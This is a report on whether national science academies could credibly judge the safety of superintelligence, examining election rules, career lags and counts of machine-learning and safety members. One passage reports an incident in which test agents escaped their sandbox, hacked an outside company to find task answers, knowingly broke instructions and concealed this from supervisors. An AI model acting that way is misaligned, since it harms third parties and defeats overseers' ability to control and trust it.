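# Academy Membership and Expertise in AI Alignment: Could a Science Academy Judge Whether Superintelligence Is Safe?

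## What is being asked of the academies

A science academy, such as the US National Academy of Sciences or the UK's Royal Society, is a national body of scientists who elect their own members and advise government. Governments often turn to academies to learn what scientists agree on. A recent proposal would prohibit building artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans at almost everything until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely. Somebody would have to establish when scientists had reached that agreement, and an academy is one candidate.

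In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, published the proposal as a one-sentence petition. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments could end it only once the public strongly supported the technology and scientists had reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". By late July 2026 the petition had 71,390 signatures. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement of the campaign, lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents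 wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from the campaign itself, but the idea of waiting for scientists to agree clearly has supporters.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, wrote in the same announcement that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Read that way, the proposal depends on the condition for lifting the prohibition, which the signatories left open. They did not say who would judge whether it had been met, or by what procedure. They also did not define what counts as "broad", or whether the scientists who count are specialists in AI, scientists in general or some group in between.

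The consensus has to be that superintelligence *will be done* safely, so a panel would have to predict what developers will do as well as judge what is technically possible. It could conclude that a safe method exists and still doubt that every company would follow it.

The Statement also puts the burden of proof on showing safety, because its prohibition stays in place until scientists agree on safety. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial, cites three surveys of the field, among them the International AI Safety Report, as evidence that experts have reached no consensus on human extinction. That may well be right, but a lack of consensus leaves the prohibition in place, so a judge who reported honest disagreement would in effect extend it.

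### Superintelligence and alignment

The institute describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No such system exists. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described superintelligence to CBS News as a cluster of AI systems that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

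Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to outlaw superintelligence altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies the term to any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI could meet this definition while falling well short of the institute's.

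In September 2026 President Trump told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported, he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* warns that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed that month, concerns AI in general. A federal request for an academy study of "super intelligence" might therefore mean ordinary AI, and an academy would need to settle the meaning before choosing anyone to do the work.

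Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. It became famous because of a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI, which trains some of the most capable models, was running a security test on its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of them escaped and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find answers to their assignment. They told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide what they were doing. CBS News also described behaviour that looked designed to escape detection.

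Nobody had trained the agents to attack companies. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who explains that OpenAI had given the models a hard cybersecurity problem and had trained them to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful. Each of those traits is useful, but together they led the agents to search for any route to success, including forbidden ones. This was a failure of alignment, not just a misunderstanding, because the agents had registered the instruction and went ahead anyway.

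Scientists disagree about how much to read into such events, including Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In October 2026, Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described an open letter in which 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for independent supervision of advanced AI. LeCun declined to sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes and provide little evidence about threats to human existence.

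He has a point about the engineering, since a better-sealed test environment would have kept the agents in, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. Much of a safety panel's job would be to decide whether good containment would still be enough for a system far more capable than the people containing it.

Informed people disagree widely about AI. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, says that building it with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. An academy that picked a panel purely for eminence could easily include people who differ this much, and its choice of panelists would partly determine the answer.

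### Other candidates for the job

Other proposed bodies would compete with an academy. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet-level federal agency, with an advisory board of AI experts to give it independent scientific advice. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ban as permanent and the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. A permanent ban, unlike the one in the Statement, would never require the board to certify a consensus that lifts it. The open letter's signatories also want a new body, which would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious safety incidents.

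The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from every region and Bengio as co-chair. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported the panel's first findings in July 2026. The panel concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If they are right, the Statement's scientific condition was not met last summer. But Bengio also signed the Statement, and people who oppose a prohibition will cite that against any verdict he helps write.

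The obvious official body in Washington is a small centre in the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Trump has meanwhile commissioned a report on AI risks from his own Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report may be good, but the advisers answer to a president who told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

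The best case for an academy is that it already exists, has a long record of advising governments, and has members who do not owe their places to whichever administration is in power. The need is also less hypothetical than in 2025. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". The Associated Press expects a new push for AI legislation when Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, against a president who resists anything that might slow the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

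### Members and study committees

The word "academy" refers to two groups of people, and much of the argument about whether an academy could judge the safety of superintelligence depends on distinguishing between them.

One group is the elected membership. Existing members choose new ones for life, usually late in their careers, in recognition of past scientific work. The National Academy of Sciences calls them members, and the Royal Society calls them Fellows. Election is an honour and carries no duty to write advice.

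The other group writes the advice. In the United States, the academies of sciences, engineering and medicine run a joint advisory organisation, the National Academies, which appoints a separate study committee for each major report. Committee members need not belong to any academy. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) names the three parent academies and gives the organisation's own description of its reports as peer-reviewed and as the evidence-based consensus of expert committees.

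So even if few or no academy members understood alignment, that would not show that an academy is unable to report on it, because the academy could appoint alignment researchers to a committee as outside experts without electing them. Electing a dozen alignment researchers next spring would not produce a report either. Membership matters indirectly, because the academy's reputation rests largely on the distinction of the people it elects, and its reports carry that reputation whoever writes them.

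The consensus in a National Academies consensus study is agreement among the committee's members, perhaps a dozen or two people, whereas the Statement requires broad agreement among scientists. A committee could agree unanimously that the field is split. It could also agree that superintelligence is safe while most specialists outside the committee disagreed, and then its report would not satisfy the Statement. An academy asked to act as judge would therefore have to find out what the wider field believes as well as reach its own view.

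### What the National Academies have done on AI

The National Academies already judge safety, as in their November 2026 report on the collision of two aircraft near Reagan National Airport in January 2025. *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* gives the main finding, that the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they managed risk around the airport. That committee could work from an accident, two responsible agencies and established aviation safety practice, whereas a committee on superintelligence would be judging a machine that nobody has built.

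Their work on AI is extensive and mostly about its uses. Kearney's article, last updated on 24 September 2026, is the National Academies' own account of how they are contributing to the debate on AI safety. It covers AI in research, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity. In it, Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, says the organisation is looking for ways to explore how people can pursue AI "safely and for the benefit of all". The table combines the work he and Kearney refer to with related entries from the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* topic page and one later event.

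| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Human control over systems that contain AI | Perspective |
| 2024 | Responsible use of AI in scientific research | Expert group |
| 2025 | AI and the future of work | Consensus study |
| 2025 | AI in the life sciences, including biosecurity | Consensus study |
| May 2025 | Code of conduct for AI in health and medicine | Special publication |
| October 2025 | Safer machine learning in high-stakes settings | Feature story |
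| April 2026 | Research priorities for securing AI systems | Public event |
| 2026 | Effects of AI on cybersecurity | Rapid expert consultation |
| October 2026 | AI in the electricity system | Workshop |

The form of an academy's work matters as much as its subject. The National Academies' *Workshops* page defines a workshop as a public-facing event where a range of participants explore topics of mutual interest. Participants need not agree on anything. Only the consensus studies on jobs and the life sciences come close to the kind of document the Statement would call for.

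Some entries touch on alignment. The 2022 perspective is about human control, and the 2025 feature is about machine learning in settings where errors have serious consequences. Speakers at the April 2026 event came from companies including Microsoft and Meta, which shows that the National Academies can attract industry researchers, at least as speakers. None of the entries addresses whether people could keep control of an AI more capable than they are.

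Activity since September has followed the same pattern. The agenda for the National Academies' October 26–27 workshop, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), included a discussion of whether AI agents can realistically be expected to run the grid on their own, which is a question about autonomy, but in a single industry. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence Applications Across the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* announces a webinar session on AI in nuclear energy and waste management. As far as public announcements show, the National Academies had not begun a study of alignment or of losing control of AI by early December 2026, though a project still taking shape might not have been announced.

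Nobody, then, has yet asked an academy to do what the Statement would require, and there is no academy panel on superintelligence to examine. It is still unclear whether an academy could staff a panel that knows enough about alignment for its verdict to be credible, and whether the academy's name would still carry the authority that made it a candidate if most of that knowledge had to come from outside experts.

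## How members are elected, and how late in their careers

Whether an academy's members understand alignment depends on whom earlier members chose, and when. Nobody can apply to join the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) or the Royal Society. Existing members propose candidates, specialists rank them by discipline, and then the wider membership votes. Most scientists who are elected have been publishing for decades.

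### Election to the National Academy of Sciences

Under the National Academy of Sciences (2025) bylaws, last amended in June 2025, a single member can propose a candidate. The proposal normally goes to a section, the group of members in one discipline. The file contains a citation of up to 50 words, a statement of up to 250 words on the candidate's achievements, and a list of up to 12 publications. Members must keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot find out how many alignment researchers a section has considered and turned down.

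The section votes twice. A candidate needs 40% of the votes in the first ballot, in September, and two-thirds in the second, in November. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting in*, an older account of the process, the psychology section usually sent three people a year to the next stage. Two sections can also consider a candidate jointly when the person's work falls between their fields. A joint candidate needs a quarter of each section's votes in the first round and a majority of the combined votes in the second. This route might help a researcher whose work on AI draws on, say, psychology.

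The academy groups its sections into six classes, and its governing Council sets a maximum number of new members for each. In the spring, a committee from each class ranks the remaining candidates and lists up to 50% more people than the class has places. Computer scientists share a class with engineers and applied physicists, so a strong AI researcher can lose a place to a strong engineer.

Every voting member then receives the lists and must vote for between one-third and two-thirds of the candidates in each class, so cell biologists help decide which computer scientists are elected. At the annual meeting in April, the members present vote on the highest-ranked candidates, and a candidate needs a two-thirds vote to be elected. They can elect at most 120 members a year.

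Only US citizens can become full members. Foreigners can become international members, who can't vote in the academy's formal elections. The bylaws limit new international members to a quarter of the yearly number, or 30 people. At most 15% of those 30 can live in the United States, which allows four people a year across all of science. This is an obstacle in a field where many researchers at American companies come from abroad.

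### Election to the Royal Society

The Royal Society asks more of nominators than the NAS does. Its statutes (2025) require two Fellows to sign a certificate based on personal knowledge of the candidate's work. The file is also longer than the NAS's. The Royal Society's *About elections* lists a full curriculum vitae, details of research achievements, a list of all scientific publications and copies of the candidate's 20 best papers. The certificates go back to 1731, but they are no easier for outsiders to study than the NAS's discussions, because the Society now keeps each one closed for 50 years (Royal Society, *Electoral reform*, 2024).

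Candidates must be citizens of Ireland or a Commonwealth country, or have lived and worked in one for at least three years. A foreign researcher at an AI company in London can therefore become a full Fellow, with a vote.

Eleven Sectional Committees, each with at least twelve people, rank the candidates. The Royal Society's *Standing Orders of Council* (2025) lists a committee for computer science, numbered 0, presumably because the Society added it to ten that already existed. Other committees assess people who have turned science into products or processes, and people whose main contribution is leadership or communication.

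The Sectional Committees vote in March. The Society's Council, which has 20 to 24 members, then hears from the committee chairs and draws up a list of up to 85 names. The physical and biological sciences can each have 27 places. Another 20 go to applied candidates and those whose work spans both areas, 8 to the leadership and communication group, and 3 to honorary and royal Fellows.

All Fellows can vote in May, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the vote. The Council puts forward no more names than there are places, and in an electronic election a Fellow votes for the whole list or for everyone on it except named individuals. Fellows can therefore reject a candidate, but they cannot use the vote to favour one field over another, which the committees and the Council have already done in drawing up the list.

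Election is competitive, with about 650 candidates in 2024. A candidacy lasts for seven elections, and anyone not elected in that time must wait three years before two Fellows can propose them again.

The hardest step for an alignment researcher in either academy's election process probably comes early. A member has to know the researcher's work well enough to nominate them, and then a group made up mostly of computer scientists from other fields has to rate that work above the best in their own fields.

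### How late election comes

The best measurement of the delay comes from *Gender gaps at the academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether women were as likely to be elected as men with the same publication record. The researchers built a year-by-year record for everyone who had published in the 13 to 16 leading journals in each of three fields, then matched those records to the lists of new academy members. This gave them the number of years between a scientist's first paper in a leading journal and election to the NAS.

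| Field | Elected 1960–1979 | Elected 1980–1999 | Elected 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 19.0 years | 23.5 years | 30.2 years |
| Economics | 26.0 years | 29.9 years | 32.5 years |
| Mathematics | 21.8 years | 24.5 years | 27.9 years |

The averages for the latest period come from only 55 psychologists, 48 economists and 115 mathematicians, but the wait rose in every field in every period. One likely reason is that the number of potential candidates grew faster than the number of new members. The number of psychologists publishing in leading journals roughly tripled between the first period and the last, from 14,771 to 43,982, while the number of new NAS psychologists in the sample rose only from 40 to 55. In mathematics, the number of authors almost quadrupled, while the number of new members rose by about half.

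The study covers only fields that publish mainly in journals. Card and colleagues say their method suits conference-based fields less well, and machine learning publishes mainly at conferences, so its lag is unmeasured. The lag could be shorter because conferences publish quickly and reputations form fast, or longer because the field has grown enormously and its researchers may face an even longer queue for election than the psychologists did. The figures from other fields are the best available guide, but they may not hold for machine learning.

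Age at election is also high. The Royal Society's *Diversity data report 2023/24* (2025), the newest edition on its website in August 2026, gives yearly average ages of 55 to 61 for new Fellows between 2013 and 2023, for both women and men. For 2023, the report's text gives an average of 59, but its table gives 61 for both sexes. Virginia Mills, a Royal Society archivist, writes that it is unusual to be elected before one's fifties and fairly exceptional to be elected under 40.

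Fellows serve for life, so the Fellowship as a whole is much older than its new entrants. In the diversity report, 14% of Fellows were 59 or younger and 41% were 76 or older.

China's figures are similar. *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an average age at election of 57.6 among 284 biomedical members of the country's two national academies. The youngest was 39 and the oldest 76, and 37 of them, or 13%, were elected before they were 50. The true average may be a little higher, because the sample included only members listed in 2025, and scientists elected at older ages in earlier decades are more likely to have died.

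Liu and colleagues also found that scientists whose supervisor belonged to an academy joined about two years younger, at 56.2 rather than 58.2, and the association remained after they adjusted for other factors. Supervisors who are members may simply attract the best students. But where only members can nominate, having studied under one presumably helps too, and most alignment researchers will not have done so.

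### What the lag means for today's researchers

A researcher who published a first major paper in 2016 would be elected to the NAS in about 2044 after the mathematicians' average wait of 28 years, or in 2048 or 2049 after the economists' average wait. Even with the 19-year wait of psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s, the election would come in 2035.

A scientist who joined in 2026 after the average mathematician's wait would have published a first leading paper in about 1998. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, almost two decades later, in 2017.

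These averages cover only people who were eventually elected, which most researchers never are, and they are a poor guide to any one person's career. But they suggest that if a government asks an academy about superintelligence in the next few years, most people who began their careers in modern AI will not be members, however good they are.

### Fast elections

Some scientists are elected much sooner. John Jumper of Google DeepMind led the work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The main AlphaFold paper appeared in 2021. The Royal Society elected him in 2025, according to its page *Dr John Jumper FRS*, which also lists the Nobel Prize in Chemistry among his awards. The NAS elected him in 2026, about five years after the paper, according to the list that Bailey-Serres (2026), an NAS member, sent to her colleagues.

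Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was elected to the Royal Society in 2022, according to published biographies, when he was in his mid-thirties. Ten years earlier he had helped build a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals, and its success set off the modern boom in machine learning.

Both men made their names with results that other scientists could check against hidden answers. AlphaFold won a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and Sutskever's network won a contest to classify images it had not seen. Mathematicians can also check a young colleague's proof, which may be why mathematics seems to have the youngest new Fellows. The Royal Society elected the mathematician Jack Thorne at 32.

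Alignment has few results of that kind. Nobody can yet run a contest to test whether a method would keep a superintelligence under control, because nobody has one. The closest thing to a breakthrough may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and chatbot developers adopted the method widely. Its inventors could plausibly win early election, though probably as much for making chatbots useful as for making them safe.

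An academy can also acquire alignment expertise by accident. The Royal Society had already elected Sutskever for other work when he began co-leading an OpenAI team on aligning superintelligence in 2023.

Election can come late in computing, even for people with outstanding records. The NAS's 2026 class also included Cleve Moler, who in the late 1970s wrote the first version of MATLAB, software that engineers worldwide use for calculations. He was elected almost half a century later.

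### How academies can speed up

Recognising a new discipline is the slowest reform. The NAS added a section for computer and information sciences around 2000, which gave computer scientists their own ballot. It did not guarantee them places, because the Council allocates places to classes and a new section shares its class's allocation. A new section also brings in no new people at first, because the bylaws let existing members transfer to it. Computer scientists now join the NAS every year, but an alignment section set up today on the same pattern might not reach that point until the 2050s.

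Special nominating groups are much faster. The NAS Council can appoint a temporary group to find candidates the sections might miss, although those candidates still go through two rounds of voting. Members can also form a voluntary group of 20 to 30 people, with at most 12 from one section and five from one institution, who sign a petition that sends a candidate straight to the class committee. The deadline is 30 November and the election is in April, so an alignment researcher could in principle go from petition to membership in five months. The Council can also make this kind of nomination itself, without signatures.

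Nomination by petition is probably the NAS's best way to elect alignment researchers. It is limited by how many members know enough about the subject to organise a petition, and candidates still need the support of the class committee and the full membership. Some sections also search for overlooked people themselves. *NAS Section Procedures* describes one section with a standing search committee that finds candidates and recruits members to nominate them. The Royal Society began setting up two similar panels as a pilot, one for physics and astronomy and one for the study of populations, but none for computer science.

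An academy can also create more places. Anderson's *Academy Elects 72 New Members* described a class of 72 as the biggest the NAS had ever elected. The 105 members reported in The Cancer Letter's *National Academy of Sciences Elects 105 Members* (2016) included 84 full members, and the NAS limit is now 120. The Royal Society published proposals to diversify its Fellowship in November 2022 and has since raised its combined limit for Fellows and Foreign Members from 62 to 109. Its places for applied and innovation candidates, the most obvious route for company scientists, rose from 10 to 20.

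The Royal Society elected 61 Fellows and Foreign Members in 2022, 80 in 2023 and, according to its *Trustees' report and financial statements 2024-2025* (2025), 94 the following year. There is no sign so far that the new Fellows are younger. The average age in 2022 was 55 for women and 58 for men, and the averages for the larger 2023 class were higher, although one year is weak evidence.

In Card and colleagues' data, electing more members went with a shorter wait in economics but not in psychology. Between 2000 and 2019, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected more than three times as many economists in their sample as the NAS did, and elected them ten years sooner on average. It also elected almost twice as many psychologists, but they waited about a year longer than those at the NAS.

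An academy's total membership changes much more slowly than its yearly class of new members. Women made up 30% of the Royal Society's new Fellows and Foreign Members in 2023, but only 14% of the total, up from 7% in 2015. Most members elected for life stay until they die, and a few resign.

The NAS had 2,617 active members after its 2024 election (National Academy of Sciences, *2024 NAS Election*, 2024) and 2,662 a year later (National Academy of Sciences, *2025 NAS Election*, 2025), and it reported 2,705 in April 2026. Each year it gained 120 members, or 4.4% of the membership, and lost about 75. If the Council took the dramatic step of reserving ten places a year for machine learning, the academy would have roughly 100 extra experts in the field after ten years, or about 3% of its members. That would be enough to staff a panel but would hardly change the academy as a whole.

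The last option is a separate academy for younger scientists. Germany founded one in 2000 and the UK in 2022. Their members serve for a few years rather than for life, so a young academy could bring in a group of alignment researchers within a year or two. But the senior academy's membership would stay the same, and a young academy's report would not carry the senior academy's name.

The National Academy of Sciences (NAS) has run Frontiers of Science, a series of symposia for early-career researchers, since 1989. Its *13 Frontiers of Science Alumni Elected to NAS Membership* reports 13 alumni among one group of newly elected members, though many of them would surely have been elected anyway. Inviting alignment researchers to the symposia would be easy and would introduce them to the people who can nominate them, but they would still have to win the same ballots as everyone else.

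## How many academy members know machine learning or alignment

On 28 April 2026 the National Academy of Sciences (NAS) elected 120 members and 25 international members. Its announcement gives each person's post and employer, so readers can see how many work on AI. This was an ordinary election, so the list shows whom members choose when they are not filling a safety panel.

The count below uses three definitions:

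- Computer scientists and statisticians are people whose listed post or main career is in computer science, statistics or data science.
- Machine learning researchers are people known mainly for building or studying systems that learn from data, as today's leading AI models do.
- Safety authors are people who have published on alignment or on the safety of advanced AI.

Every machine learning researcher and every safety author in the class is also a computer scientist or statistician. One of the two safety authors is not a machine learning researcher.

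| Elected in 2026 | Listed employer | Known mainly for | Machine learning researcher? | Safety author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas, Austin | Quantum computing | No | Yes |
| Peter Bartlett | UC Berkeley (emeritus) | Theory of machine learning | Yes | No |
| Andrei Broder | Google Research | Web search | No | No |
| Robert Calderbank | Duke | Error-correcting codes | No | No |
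| Jianqing Fan | Princeton | Statistics of large data sets | Arguable | No |
| Andrew Gelman | Columbia | Bayesian statistics | No | No |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | AlphaFold | Yes | No |
| Dan Jurafsky | Stanford | Language processing by computer | Yes | Yes |
| Liza Levina | University of Michigan | Statistics of networks | No | No |
| Cleve Moler | MathWorks | MATLAB | No | No |
| Art Owen (international) | Stanford | Sampling and simulation methods | No | No |
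| Sebastian Seung | Princeton | Neural networks and brain mapping | Arguable | No |
| Eero Simoncelli | New York University | Vision in brains and machines | Arguable | No |
| Salil Vadhan | Harvard | Theory of computation, data privacy | No | No |

Computer scientists and statisticians made up 14 of the 145 people elected, or 9.7%. Three were machine learning researchers (2.1%) and two were safety authors (1.4%). Without international members, the shares are similar, at 10.8%, 2.5% and 1.7% of the 120 full members.

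Only three people in the class work for companies, and all three are in the table. Broder and Jumper work for Google, and Moler works for the firm that makes MATLAB. Nobody in the class lists OpenAI, Anthropic or an alignment nonprofit as an employer.

### Where the coding is arguable

Machine learning is the hardest of the three to classify. Fan's title at Princeton includes the words "machine learning", but he became known for his work in statistical theory. Seung did important early work on how neural networks learn, then spent much of his career mapping the wiring of brains. Simoncelli studies how brains process images, and engineers use his methods to measure image quality. Counting all three would raise the number of machine learning researchers from three to six, or 4.1% of the class.

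A stricter count could exclude Jumper, who won a chemistry prize for work on proteins, and Jurafsky, who is a linguist as well as a computer scientist. That would leave only Bartlett, who studies when a system trained on some examples will work on new ones.

The count of statisticians can be checked against IMS (2026), in which the Institute of Mathematical Statistics named six of its members or fellows in the class. Five are in the table. The sixth, James Robins, works in Harvard's epidemiology department but is well known to statisticians for his methods of working out cause and effect from medical data. Adding him would bring the computer scientists and statisticians to 15. Leaving him out and also removing Jumper, Seung and Simoncelli, who could be counted as scientists in other subjects, would bring the total to 11. The share stays between 7.6% and 10.3%.

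A count of machine learning researchers understates how many members could follow a technical argument about AI, because people also know things outside their main field. Gelman, Levina and Owen could probably tell whether a company had run enough safety tests to support its claims, and a safety panel would badly need someone who can. But not every good statistician understands how models behave.

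### The two safety authors

Aaronson is the clearest case. In a November 2022 lecture, Aaronson (2022) said he had worked on AI safety for "all of five months" and called himself "a quantum computing person". He had taken leave to work at OpenAI on what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. He planned to stay for a year, spending 30% of his time on his quantum research centre and his students. He was still there as a visiting scientist when Filan (2023) interviewed him the following April.

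Aaronson's planned year at OpenAI became two. He worked on the superintelligence alignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both recruited him. After they resigned in May 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave would end that summer as scheduled. So his safety work at OpenAI lasted from about June 2022 to the summer of 2024, and his official biography at the World Science Festival also gives its length as two years. His NAS entry mentions only the University of Texas, which shows that a count of employers can miss relevant experience.

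His main project at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden pattern in a chatbot's text that would let others identify the text as the chatbot's. A watermark helps against cheating and propaganda, so it is safety work, but it is doubtful whether it is alignment work. His later plans, which are closer to alignment, include theoretical problems in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising an AI on work that people struggle to check themselves). He added that he had avoided thinking about AI's dangers for 15 years, which "now seems like a huge mistake".

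Jurafsky is easier to overlook because he is not known as a safety researcher. But he co-wrote a 2024 paper on KTO, a method of training a language model on people's simple approvals and disapprovals of its answers, and the paper's title describes the method as "model alignment". He has also co-written studies of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. This is alignment work on today's chatbots, and whether it would help anyone judge a superintelligence is a separate question.

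Two is a minimum, because a full search of publications might find an economist or a statistician in the class with a paper on AI risk. Finding four more such members would raise the share to only slightly above 4%.

### The rest of the NAS

The 2026 class included unusually many members from computing. The table applies the same definitions to the three previous classes, starting with the list from the National Academy of Sciences (2023), and counts international members in every class.

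| Class | Computer scientists and statisticians | Machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 of 143: Boneh, Dongarra, Etheridge, Hinton, Kass, Katabi, Khot, Koller, Xihong Lin, Watts | Hinton, Koller |
| 2024 | 6 of 144: Aharonov, Chung, Indyk, Kleinrock, Rus, Sifakis | None |
| 2025 | 8 of 150: Barber, Bengio, Brooks, Impagliazzo, Kannan, Kavraki, Jun Liu, Nagin | Bengio |
| 2026 | 14 of 145 | Bartlett, Jumper, Jurafsky |

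Over the four years, six of the 582 people elected were machine learning researchers, or about 1%. The share would still be under 1.5% if it included the roboticists Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Rodney Brooks. Most of the other computer scientists work on subjects such as cryptography, algorithms and networks, and their training does not prepare them to judge how a large language model will behave.

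The size of the NAS's computer science section would be a useful check. The academy's election announcements do not give it, but it can be roughly estimated. Wright (2021), in *National Academy of Sciences Elects 120 Members and 30 International Members!*, counted five computing researchers in that year's class of 150. If the academy had elected five a year since it created the section around 2000, the total would be about 130. Deaths would lower that figure, and the members who transferred in at the start would raise it. If 130 is about right, the section has 4% of the academy's 3,262 members and international members, and only some of the people in the section work on machine learning.

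### The engineering academy and the Royal Society

The National Academy of Engineering (NAE), one of the other two academies that make up the National Academies, is a natural place to look for AI expertise because it elects many people from companies. It also publishes a sentence explaining each election, which makes its choices easier to study.

The National Academy of Engineering (2025) announced 150 people in its class of 2025, of whom 17, or 11%, worked mainly in computing. They were Acero, Almeida, Bahl, Cao, Coleman, Comaniciu, Estrin, Jassy, Kavraki, Lozano-Pérez, Manferdelli, Manning, Matarić, Russell, Satyanarayanan, Yuan and Lixia Zhang. An older class may have had a larger share. Communications of the ACM's *Nae's Newest Members Include 17 Computer Scientists* reported 17 out of 106, though the magazine may have used a wider definition.

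Many of the 17 work in computing but don't research AI. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, was elected for building its cloud computing business, and Eric Yuan for founding Zoom. Only three of the 150 explanations contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". They are for Stuart Russell; Venkat Venkatasubramanian, who applied AI to chemical plants and drug manufacturing; and Jon Atli Benediktsson, who analyses data from sensors. Adding Christopher Manning for language processing, Alex Acero for speech technology and Dorin Comaniciu for medical imaging brings the number to six, or 4%. That matches the most generous figure for the NAS in 2026, so the NAE's advantage in machine learning is smaller than its reputation for practical work might suggest.

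The NAE does have expertise in safety engineering, which the NAS mostly lacks. Six of the 2025 explanations mention safety, covering subjects such as nuclear power plants, earthquakes, transport accidents and chemical processes. Engineers in these fields have had to decide whether a dangerous system is safe enough to run. They could teach a panel a lot about evidence, margins of error and accidents, even if they had never trained a neural network.

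The National Academy of Engineering (NAE) elected 130 members and 28 international members in 2026, according to TAMEST (2026), the Texas academy of medicine, engineering, science and technology. The class included Doug Burger of Microsoft, who works on computer hardware. The Stanford Daily's *Three Stanford professors elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2026) also lists Terry Winograd, who around 1970 built a famous program for understanding English. He turned 80 the month he was elected.

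Kenneth McMillan's election that year bears more directly on safety. The Grainger College of Engineering's *Nine Grainger engineers and affiliates elected to prestigious National Academy of Engineering* (2026) reports that he was honoured for formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that hardware or software meets its specification. Some alignment researchers hope to prove similar things about AI, but nobody can yet specify what "safe" means for a system as general as a chatbot.

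The Royal Society is harder to compare because computer science shares its places with about five other physical-science committees. An even split would give computer science four or five new Fellows a year. Some AI researchers enter through other subjects, as Jumper might have. The Society has been quicker than most academies to recognise people at AI companies, electing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in 2018, four years before Sutskever.

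### Members who work on AI safety

The list below covers living members of these academies, in any class, who have done serious work on the safety of advanced AI. It includes people who have published technical research and two, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have contributed mainly by arguing publicly for precautions. Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Philip Torr all co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI.

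| Person | Academy and year of election | Work that earned election | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | NAS 2026 | Quantum computing and complexity theory | Watermarking and safety theory at OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Royal Society 2020, NAS (international) 2025 | Deep learning | Chairs the International AI Safety Report, designs safer kinds of AI |
| Shafi Goldwasser | NAS 2004, NAE 2005 | Cryptography | Proofs about hidden backdoors and the limits of safety filters |
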